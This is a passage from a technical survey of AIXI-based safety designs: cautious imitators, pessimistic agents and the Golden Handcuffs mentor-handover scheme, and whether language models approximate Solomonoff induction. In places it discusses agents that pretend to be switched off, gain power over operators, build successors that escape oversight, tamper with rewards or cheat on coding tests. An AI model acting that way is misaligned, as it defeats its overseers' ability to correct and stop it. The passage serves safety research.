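Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. This imitator ranks its models of the person by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the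 imitator asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are two leading models. One gives the left button a probability of 0.7 and the right button 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator presses left with probability 0.5, presses right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

If the true model of the person is among the leading ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent therefore diverges from the person no more than it diverges from this imitator, so limiting the second divergence also limits the first. An ordinary imitator doesn't provide this guarantee. A hypothesis with the clause "after $E$, maximise reward" can no longer make any action more likely. If it is among the leading models when $E$ happens, its predictions differ from the others', and the imitator is likely to ask what to do.

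The true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is $2^{-30}$ and $\alpha$ is $2^{-40}$, this bound is about 99.9%. The designers have to estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for estimating $w$. They also assume that one of the imitator's models describes the person exactly, though they accept that this is often unrealistic.

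The number of questions the imitator will ask is hard to predict. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is provably finite, so questions become rarer but may never stop. If the probability of asking in round $t$ fell as $t^{-0.4}$, the imitator would ask about 6,600 questions in its first million rounds.

In the toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator has 531,441 models of the travel agent's choices. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which would contain a request. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes for this example is about $10^{50}$, so the guarantee is far too weak to predict how often a real system would ask for help, though the example suggests that the method could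 be practical.

Another theorem limits the probability of events that would be very unlikely if the person were in charge, but this bound is also weak. With two actions, $w = 1/1{,}000$ and $\alpha$ equal to one in a million, it rules out an event, even in a single round, only if the person's probability of causing it is below about $10^{-16{,}000{,}000}$, so it is useful mainly for things the person would never do. The KL limit is weak in a similar way, because a budget of 30 bits still allows the agent to do something the person would do one time in a billion.

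Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the leading hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same possibility. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a related method that a computer can run. The method draws an output from one of several models at random and is less likely to accept it if some of the others give it a low probability. If it accepts nothing after a fixed number of tries, it gives no answer. If at least two of three models are safe, it never accepts an output to which those two give zero probability.

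Even if this method worked perfectly, it would restrict what the agent can achieve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. A person might reward a cure for malaria that involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance, and aim for an agent that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic. The mentor-guided agent that Ebtekar and Cohen later proposed is less restricted, because it maximises expected reward almost all the time.

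## Can a universal agent be made to defer in novel situations?

An imitator that asks for help is safe largely because it doesn't try to outperform the person it imitates. A universal agent does try, but its predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and exploring those without guidance eventually leads it into traps. Several researchers therefore have the agent maximise reward in familiar situations and hand control to a mentor in unfamiliar ones. The designers then don't have to list every possible disaster, but the agent needs a way to tell which situations are unfamiliar.

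### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its world models by weight and keeps just enough of the top ones for their combined weight to exceed a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It scores each policy by its value in the kept model where that policy does worst, and follows the policy with the highest score.

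Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual road or a new shortcut, and has three models of the world.

| World model | Weight | Value of usual road | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is clear | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The shortcut floods | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both roads are about to collapse | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

AIXI averages over all three models and takes the shortcut, which has an average value of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for the usual road. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.95$ keeps the top two models. The worst case is 0.5 on the usual road and 0.1 on the shortcut, so it takes the usual road. With $\beta = 0.99$, the agent keeps all three models and the worst case is 0 whatever it does, so it calls its mentor.

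The agent also calls the mentor when the mentor might do much better. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It hands over if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. With $\beta = 0.95$, suppose it draws the world in which the shortcut is clear and a mentor who would take it. The mentor's value is 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent hands over with a probability of 20%. It can then learn about the shortcut by watching the mentor use it.

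Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of calling the mentor shrinks to zero. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. If $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true world,

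$$\Pr[\text{the agent is the first to cause } E] \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}$$

where $c_E$ is smaller for events that are harder to describe. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no data can separate the two worlds, so the imaginary one keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the real one's weight. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the imaginary world stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ is worth nothing there. The agent therefore does something else or calls the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even recognise the harm when it occurs.

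The agent has to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the mentor has controlled the agent long enough to raise the true world's weight to 1/2, and $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent has to consider models that cover all but about five billionths of its belief.

The agent's level of pessimism affects how useful it can be. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would often outperform a human mentor, because people overlook many patterns that their evidence supports with 99% confidence. But by the same reasoning, an agent that ignores only five billionths of its belief can reliably exploit a pattern only when it is almost completely certain of it.

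Even so, the agent doesn't become an imitator. Suppose choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 1/2. A mentor who chooses by tossing a fair coin gets 0.75 on average. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is, so an observer could eventually tell the agent from the mentor.

They also suggest that pessimism might discourage reward tampering. If reward depends on a keyboard in one leading model and on the operators' satisfaction in another, seizing the keyboard would earn little reward in the second model, so a pessimist has no reason to try it. They don't consider this settled, because it depends on the second model remaining among the leading ones.

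### A penalty that never arrives

Golden Handcuffs, Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 design, averages over hypotheses as AIXI does but widens the range of rewards that those hypotheses can predict. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes programs that give a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose.

We scale values so that a reward of 1 in every round has value 1. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to receiving $-L$ in every round from now on. If that doesn't happen, the future is worth at most 1, so

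$$V \le (1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

A mentor acts whenever the best value the agent can expect is $-1$ or lower. With $L = 99$, the bound is $1-100p$, so the mentor takes over by the time $p$ reaches 0.02.

The penalty also affects the agent's choices below this threshold. Suppose a familiar plan earns 0.5 per round with no risk, while a new scheme would earn 1 per round but has a 0.6% chance of bringing the permanent penalty. The scheme is worth 0.4 per round on average, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. If the worst possible reward were 0, the scheme would be worth 0.994 and the agent would try it.

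A dogmatic prior can keep an agent following one chosen policy for ever. Golden Handcuffs instead makes the agent treat a penalty as possible after any simple new event, and this deterrent weakens as such events pass without a penalty.

The loss bound for Bayes mixtures limits how long the threat can last. Each time the agent gives some probability to a negative reward and none arrives, its predictions lose a little compared with those of the true environment. The total expected loss can't exceed $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, so the agent can't keep expecting the penalty for ever. Ebtekar and Cohen show that, if real rewards are never negative, the expected number of rounds that meet the safety condition is at most

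$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

With $L = 99$, a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, this comes to about 690,000 rounds over an infinite lifetime.

The agent also needs to learn from its mentors when it sees no danger, since it might otherwise settle for a poor but familiar routine. So in each round $t$ when it is in control, it starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$. These periods become rarer but slowly get longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a period that starts around the millionth round lasts about 230 rounds, and the agent waits about 100 rounds on average between periods, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. This share vanishes only slowly, falling to about a quarter around the billionth round and 4% around the trillionth.

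### Knowing when to stop

Stopping complexity helps explain why the agent should expect the penalty in new situations in particular. The concept grew out of work in *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) on the complexity and randomness of moments in time.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. An instruction like "take exit number 48,611" requires more information as the number grows, but "take the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because a driver at that exit doesn't yet know that the bridge comes next.

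The stopping complexity of the present moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly now, without looking at anything that comes later. If the agent has just sent its first email to the White House, a short program can wait for such an email and halt. On an ordinary day, the shortest program may have to count millions of rounds before halting. A low stopping complexity therefore means that the moment is novel in some simple way.

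Such moments are scarce. Andreev and colleagues show that fewer than $2^n$ moments in any history have a complexity below $n$ bits. For example, at most 1,023 moments can have a complexity below 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

Ebtekar and Cohen connect this measure to the penalty. Given any world model that fits the agent's history and any program $q$ that halts now, we can build a new program that copies the world model until $q$ halts and then gives $-L$ for ever. The new program has made the same predictions as the world model so far, so past data are no evidence against it. It is longer than the world model only by the length of $q$ and a fixed instruction for running the two together.

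Suppose $q$ takes 10 bits and the instruction takes 5. The agent then gives the permanent penalty a probability of at least $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000. This hardly affects its plans when $L = 99$, but when $L = 100{,}000$ its best possible value is about $-2$, so a mentor takes over. The exact condition adds up the contributions of all the programs that halt now, so a moment that is novel in several ways triggers the mentor more easily.

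The same construction defeated the KL limit on imitators. Golden Handcuffs uses it to help the designers, because a clause that predicts disaster after $E$ adds as little to a program's length as the clause "maximise reward".

Some situations that count as novel under this measure are harmless. For example, the agent may call its mentor at round $2^{20}$ because that number has a short description, even though nothing unusual has happened. This only wastes the mentor's time.

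### Who goes first?

The safety guarantee follows from the link between novelty and the penalty. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can decide, from the history and the latest action, whether an event $E$ has occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$, which doesn't depend on $E$, such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimising part of the agent never triggers $E$ until one of the mentors has done so. If the mentors would never cause a catastrophe with a short enough description, the agent won't cause it either.

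Cohen and Hutter's guarantee can fail with some small probability, and it requires more pessimism if the true world has a low weight. The Golden Handcuffs guarantee has no such probability of failure, and the $L$ it needs doesn't depend on the complexity of the true world. But the designers still have to choose $L$ without knowing how complicated the relevant disasters are.

A larger $L$ can also keep the agent from repeating a mistake that a mentor made once. If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum, the mentors have to trigger $E$ about 37 times before the optimiser might do so. If $E$ happens by accident, for example because something breaks, a mentor takes over at once and can shut the agent down.

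### Keeping up with the mentors

The agent also has to be useful. Regret measures how much worse an agent does than some standard, here the best of its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen bound regret by counting the rounds in which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's by at least a small margin $\varepsilon$. The expected number of such rounds among the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$ in the exponent, the bound on their share of all rounds falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as much experience.

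In each round, this theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise such comparisons, including the one in Cohen and Hutter's paper, for ignoring the effects of earlier mistakes. An agent already in a trap can pass this test, just as it can be asymptotically optimal. The performance theorem for Golden Handcuffs has the same weakness, so protection from traps has to come from the safety guarantee, which covers only traps with short descriptions.

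Safety is also in tension with performance. The table assumes a single mentor and uses the earlier figures of a 0.99 discount and a 100-bit true environment. Its last column gives the number of rounds before Ebtekar and Cohen's explicit bound on the squared shortfalls becomes tighter than the bound that every agent meets.

| $L$ | Probability of permanent $-L$ that brings in the mentor | Largest $K(E)+C$ covered | Most rounds of safety handover expected | Rounds before the performance bound is informative |
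|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 in 100 | 6 bits | 690,000 | $2\times10^{19}$ |
| $2^{20}$ (about a million) | 2 in a million | 20 bits | 7 billion | $3\times10^{43}$ |
| $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) | 2 in a trillion | 40 bits | $8\times10^{15}$ | $4\times10^{79}$ |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might do far better. But they do not guarantee that an agent with a large $L$ would become useful within a realistic time. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that only experiments can show whether a workable compromise exists.

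Twenty bits is also only about two and a half characters of ordinary text, and $C$ uses up some of it. Each further bit doubles the required penalty, so an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs an $L$ of about $10^{301}$. A program that recognises from camera images that someone has been injured would probably be much longer than 1,000 bits.

Giving the agent background knowledge might help. An oracle like the one in Ebtekar and colleagues' version of Solomonoff induction could hold a trained image classifier, which would make the description of an injury much shorter. But the oracle would also shorten the descriptions of many harmless events, and the agent would have to call its mentor for those too.

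The guarantee doesn't cover a harm that has no short description. For example, an agent could ruin a town's economy through thousands of ordinary purchases, none of which stands out. A complicated harm may still begin with a simple new event, such as the agent's first use of a bank account, which would give the mentor a chance to stop it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will begin that way.

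### Other ways to ask for help

Stronger performance guarantees are possible for agents that consider fewer possible worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) compares the agent with the best possible policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the world and an advisor. It takes an action only if the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

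Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. A safe advisor can therefore be quite incompetent, and the agent can still learn to do much better. But the bound on regret grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that considers every program. It also requires a finite number of states, which rules out treating the whole history as the state.

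Another approach measures how far a situation is from those in which the mentor has already helped. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, less reliably as the distance between them grows. Even with this assumption, the paper proves that in the worst case any agent either keeps asking for help at a substantial rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This result is compatible with the Golden Handcuffs guarantee because that guarantee doesn't cover complicated catastrophes.

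Better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the time horizon grows, the rate at which the agent asks questions and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both approach zero. Their 2025 paper extends the result to agents that also collect reward, and compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state.

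This agent is much easier to compute because it doesn't need a Bayesian posterior over all programs. But it has to ask enough questions to cover the space of possible situations. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, and ignoring constants, the agent would need about $10^{22}$ rounds before the bound on its average regret fell to 0.1. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also acknowledge that the agent has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

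Stopping complexity does not need a distance measure, because the universal prior determines what counts as novel. However, stopping complexity is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter make an approximation possible by restricting the hypotheses and events to those that a program can handle quickly, but the approximation is still extremely slow.

### Good surprises and new agents

Golden Handcuffs can block welcome surprises as well as disasters. If none of the mentors could cure a disease, and a short program could recognise the cure, a large enough $L$ would stop the agent from producing it. More capable or adventurous mentors would let the agent achieve more, but the guarantee requires every mentor to avoid $E$, so one reckless mentor could void it.

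A mentor must also be safe in the situations it inherits. The optimiser plans as if it will never hand over control, so it may start a process that is dangerous to leave half finished. A mentor that would never have started that process might not know how to end it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to remain safe when they take over from other policies.

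An agent that plans as if no handover will occur has no reason to spend resources on avoiding one. Safely interruptible agents ignore future interruptions for the same reason. Ebtekar and Cohen consider a related design, in which an agent plans as if its off switch did nothing. Such an agent might notice that its operators expect the switch to work and would dismantle the agent if it kept moving after they used the switch. It could then pretend to be off, or try to gain power over the operators. Ebtekar and Cohen expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust, because the agent's own estimate of its prospects triggers the handover and a mentor can then deal with failures that nobody foresaw.

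However, the mentor controls only the original agent. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the override, and that a mentor who later took over the original might be unable to stop the successor. The safety guarantee would prevent this if "the agent has built a successor" had a short enough description and no mentor had ever built one. But an agent whose job is writing software starts new programs every day, and it may take a long description to distinguish a successor from those other programs.

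## How far do these results apply to neural networks trained today?

Most of the agents in these theorems predict with a Bayes mixture over programs and choose actions by expected reward. Developers build today's leading AI systems differently, by training a neural network to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to change how it behaves. The theorems can still be informative about such a system if training happens to give it similar predictions and a similar goal. A network could have one without the other, and researchers have much better evidence about networks' predictions than about their goals.

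### Language models as compressors

Any predictor can be used to compress data. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurs, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. Any number in the final interval identifies the whole message, and writing one down takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, where $w$ is the interval's width. This width is the probability the predictor gave the message, so the compressed file is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total log loss in bits. Training a language model to reduce its log loss therefore also trains it to compress.

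Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to test language models on data very different from text. Each model compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia text, one of greyscale image patches and one of recorded speech, in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The first four rows are standard compression programs; PNG is designed for images and FLAC for sound.

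| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2, counting its parameters | 1,408.9 | 1,453.4 | 1,423.1 |

Llama 2 learned mainly from text, yet it compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The larger Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. A small network trained on text more than doubled the size of both, so training on text doesn't automatically produce this ability. The parameters of Llama 2 and Chinchilla stayed fixed throughout, so both models must have learned the regularities of each piece of data from its earlier bytes, much as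 Solomonoff induction learns from the sequence it is given. These models are now old, but the experiment still shows how general a text predictor can be.

The comparison leaves out the size of the network's parameters, as the last row of the table shows. The loss bound for Solomonoff induction counts the length of each hypothesis, and Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes, so the parameters and the compressed data together are 14 times as large as the original data. One could count the training script instead of the parameters and train the network on the data while compressing it, but Delétang and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for their models. One could also put the parameters in the oracle that Ebtekar and colleagues added to Solomonoff induction, where a program can use them while adding almost nothing to its length. We would then have to compare the network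 with a universal mixture that has access to the same parameters, and nobody can compute that mixture.

Compression is also a weak test of whether a system finds short programs. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) that a compressor can succeed by exploiting repeated patterns alone. A short program can generate the digits of π, but gzip finds almost no repetition in them to exploit.

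In one experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several methods the first 16 bits of a sequence and had them predict the next 64. Context tree weighting, the prediction method used in MC-AIXI-CTW, had a much lower log loss than a small network trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89), but both got only about 54% of the later bits right, when guessing would get 50%. A method that searched through programs consistent with the first 16 bits got 65% right when it gave shorter programs more weight, and 75% when it weighted them all equally. This supports searching for programs, but gives little support for preferring short ones. The search was already restricted to four simple families of programs, which probably provided much of the benefit that a preference for short programs would otherwise provide.

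### A preference that comes before the data

The no-free-lunch results imply that a learner can generalise only if it prefers some hypotheses before it sees any data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in small networks that read seven bits and output one. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. They set the parameters of an untrained network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

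Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function $f$ fell roughly as $2^{-K(f)}$, as in the universal prior, although $K$ here is a computable estimate based on repeated patterns. The strength of this preference matters because there are far more complicated functions than simple ones. About $2^{10}$ functions have a complexity of 10 bits, and about $2^{100}$ have a complexity of 100 bits. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two groups are equally likely. If the probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, the 100-bit group would be about 35 trillion times more likely than the 10-bit group.

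Mingard and colleagues weakened the networks' preference for simple functions by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the number of complicated ones. They trained networks with the original and the weakened preference on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes on those, then tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complicated. Larger networks showed a similar pattern on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

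This is better evidence of a built-in bias than good performance alone, because the experiment changed the bias and measured the effect. However, like gzip, the complexity measure would miss a short program whose output looks irregular. The networks also classify fixed inputs, while a language model predicts long sequences. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the training method adds.

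Researchers can partly explain why networks might have this preference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that an unusually large share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to compute one of these functions, and narrow networks resemble small circuits. It is still unknown whether the preference extends to every function with a short program.

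*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects Solomonoff induction with singular learning theory, which studies models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same predictions. The theory's main quantity, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures how quickly the share of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as we demand a closer fit. In an ordinary model without redundant parameters, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, and redundancy makes it smaller.

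Troiani and Murfet construct one program that draws parameters at random, in finer and finer detail, and generates data from them. The detail increases fast enough that the errors from rounding the parameters have a finite total. Since this program is part of the universal mixture $M$, the mixture's loss on $n$ independent data points satisfies

$$-\log M(X^n) \le nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n + \text{a bounded term}$$

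where $nL_n(w_0)$ is the loss of the best parameter setting $w_0$. The theorem thus puts an upper limit on what Solomonoff induction loses by not knowing $w_0$ in advance. For a million data points, the term $\lambda \log n$ comes to about 10,000 bits if $\lambda$ is 500 and about 1,000 bits if it is 50.

The theorem links two notions of simplicity by showing that the universal mixture predicts well whenever a model with a low learning coefficient does. It doesn't show that networks approximate the mixture, because the inequality only limits the mixture's loss and would hold even if trained networks predicted very badly. Troiani and Murfet also assume Bayesian learning and independent data, and they tested no trained networks.

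### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that results about Solomonoff induction apply to large language models. For any text $x$, they construct programs that contain a compressed version of $x$ and use a language model to decompress and continue it. These programs are among those that Solomonoff induction considers, so their total weight $\overline{M}(x)$ is at most $M(x)$, the weight that the universal prior gives $x$. Training reduces the model's loss on $x$, which shortens the compressed version and increases $\overline{M}(x)$. Wan and Mei conclude that training brings the model closer to the universal prior, and that its prediction of the next token approximates Solomonoff's.

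The first step is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Raising a lower bound doesn't show that it is close to the quantity it bounds. Together, the other programs that produce $x$ may have far more weight and predict something different. Zenil and colleagues note that in a later version, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that $\overline{M}$ is close to $M$.

Wan and Mei's construction would also work for gzip, because any compressor can serve as a predictor, so it doesn't show anything special about language models. They leave out the length of the model's parameters by building them into the universal machine. Sterkenburg's objection applies here too, because any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction if we can choose the machine to suit it.

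Zenil and colleagues start from the training objective. A model that minimises its expected log loss, with no limit on what it can represent, reproduces the distribution of its training data. The objective does not weight programs by length, so any resemblance to Solomonoff induction must come from the data or the network's own bias. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could still learn to do something like Solomonoff induction.

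Ebtekar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) chose training data to teach a network universal prediction. The data were the outputs of random programs with a limit on running time. Apart from the time limit, the best possible predictor of such data is the universal mixture, so a network that learned perfectly would approximate Solomonoff induction. Ordinary training could therefore produce a universal predictor, but the experiment doesn't show that training on human text does. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the synthetic data can't fully explain good predictions on unfamiliar sequences, because by the no-free-lunch argument the network must also have started with a suitable bias.

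Zenil and colleagues tested existing language models. They listed 177,591 simple rules for generating sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as "repeat 01" or "compute each digit from the previous two", and gave shorter rules more weight. They built a reference mixture that gives 90% of its weight to these rules and 10% to a counting method, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. By the loss bound, the mixture's total loss is at most $\log_2 10$ (about 3.32) bits higher than the counting method's.

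Zenil and colleagues ran 26 versions of language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on the same kind of sequences. On the sequence where each model did worst, the best model trailed the counting method by 4.5 bits after 24 digits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128. They followed six of the models for 256 digits. The gap settled at a roughly constant 7 to 13 bits for three of them, and for the other three it kept growing by 20% to 50% each time the sequence doubled in length.

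The 3.32-bit limit is strict because it comes from the 10% weight that Zenil and colleagues gave the counting method. Solomonoff induction gives that method a weight of 2 to the minus its program length, and a program for it would probably take more than 3.32 bits on any ordinary machine. A gap that settles at 7 or even 13 bits is therefore compatible with Solomonoff induction, but one that grows without limit is not, and 256 digits are too few to establish unlimited growth. In another of their tests, the models gave some probability to sequences that none of the listed rules can produce. Solomonoff induction would fail that test too, since it gives every sequence some probability.

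Zenil and colleagues ignored any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model. In one family of models, larger versions seemed to favour short rules more strongly, but most of this trend disappeared when a space followed each digit. Additional training to follow instructions or to reason made little difference in the two families they tested for this. They don't apply their conclusion to newer frontier systems such as Fable and Astra, which they regard as better candidates because these systems also construct and test explicit models.

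Networks have some preference for simplicity, and large ones can adapt to unfamiliar data without further training, but neither finding shows that they have the loss bound of a universal mixture. Theorems that need this bound for every computable environment, such as the Golden Handcuffs guarantees, can't yet be applied to language models. The argument about penalties for departing from human behaviour requires only that the imitator give some noticeable probability to a simple change of behaviour after a new event. The Mixtral experiment suggests that a language model may be close enough to Solomonoff induction for part of that argument to apply.

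### What reward does during training

AIXI chooses actions by predicting their reward, but a trained network may contain no such prediction. In typical reinforcement learning, the network makes many attempts at a task, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. The algorithm uses the reward to make these adjustments, but the network itself may never receive it as input. On this basis, Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target, and that what the network ends up pursuing depends on which internal processes the adjustments strengthened.

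Suppose a cleaning robot never reaches its operator's reward button during training. Training strengthens whatever led it to clean. If we later put the button within reach, AIXI in the robot's place would press it as soon as it expected this to bring more reward than cleaning. The trained robot might ignore the button, because training never made pressing it more likely. But if the robot had pressed the button once during training and received a high reward, training would have made it more likely to press the button again. If Turner is right, reward tampering is therefore still possible, but we can't infer it merely from the fact that a system was trained with reward.

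In the discussion below *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Cole Wyeth accepts that current systems don't receive rewards throughout their operation as AIXI does, but expects this to change as developers give them longer tasks and let them keep learning. A system that worked for weeks would probably undergo many reward-based adjustments. A capable one might infer from these adjustments how well it was doing, and developers might also show it the reward directly to help steer it. It would then be in much the same position as AIXI, though this doesn't settle whether it would care about the reward.

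Wyeth considers three ways a trained system might not keep pursuing reward. Rewards might stop having any effect after training, so that the goal the system had learned no longer made sense. The system might come to treat rewards as just another part of the physical world and stop valuing them, while continuing to collect them until it could safely stop. Or its goal might have been something else all along, which coincided with reward until circumstances changed.

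Discussions with Michael Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the last two. Developers reward these systems almost only for success, across a very wide range of tasks, and a network that generalises well should learn what all those tasks have in common. Wyeth asks why a change of date that could alter a system's goal wouldn't also destroy its abilities. He remains unsure, and he thinks a system that pursues reward is dangerous by default too.

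The comparison with abilities works best against strange goals with a built-in exception, but many substitutes for reward are ordinary. A coding system might have the goal of making its programs pass their tests, which is no more complicated than the goal of getting reward and requires the same programming skills. Someone could then change how the system earns reward without affecting its goal or its abilities. Cohen's exception for chess programs is similar. Varied training makes such substitutes less likely because it creates more situations where pursuing them and pursuing reward require different actions, but it removes only those that lead to lower reward somewhere in training.

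### Short tasks and guarded rewards

A commenter on the announcement of AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that Ebtekar and Wyeth launched in July 2026, raises a more practical objection. In theory, the commenter says, one can define a series of agents that plan further and further ahead and converge to something like AIXI. But it doesn't follow that the systems companies actually train will converge in this way, and the commenter sees little reason to expect it.

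On this view, developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, and they choose training methods under which the signal works. At present they first train a model on text and then give it fairly short tasks with a relatively secure reward channel. Short tasks are easier to judge than a year of activity, and the shared background in text may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. Developers have a strong reason to keep these features, because without them they could not teach the model what they want. The AIXI framework takes the reward as given, so it leaves out whether the reward communicates anything. The commenter would find the AIXI view more convincing if someone described a realistic series of systems that get steadily better at serving people until one suddenly stops responding to the signal.

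Short tasks alone provide limited protection. BoMAI also needs a sealed room to protect its reward during its short episodes, whereas a coding system often works in the same environment as the tests that determine its reward. Short tasks give the coding system little reason to plan long-term to control its reward, but it still has a strong incentive to alter a test during the current task. The protection also weakens if developers lengthen the tasks, as Wyeth expects.

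Experiments confirm that models exploit such opportunities, but they don't settle whether the models' goal is reward. An agent that pursued reward would have learned to cheat on the programming tests that Golechha and colleagues used, but so would a network with no concept of reward, because training strengthens whatever scored well and the prompt had already described the cheats. The silent teachers in the Mixtral experiment could also have found their strategy by trial and error.

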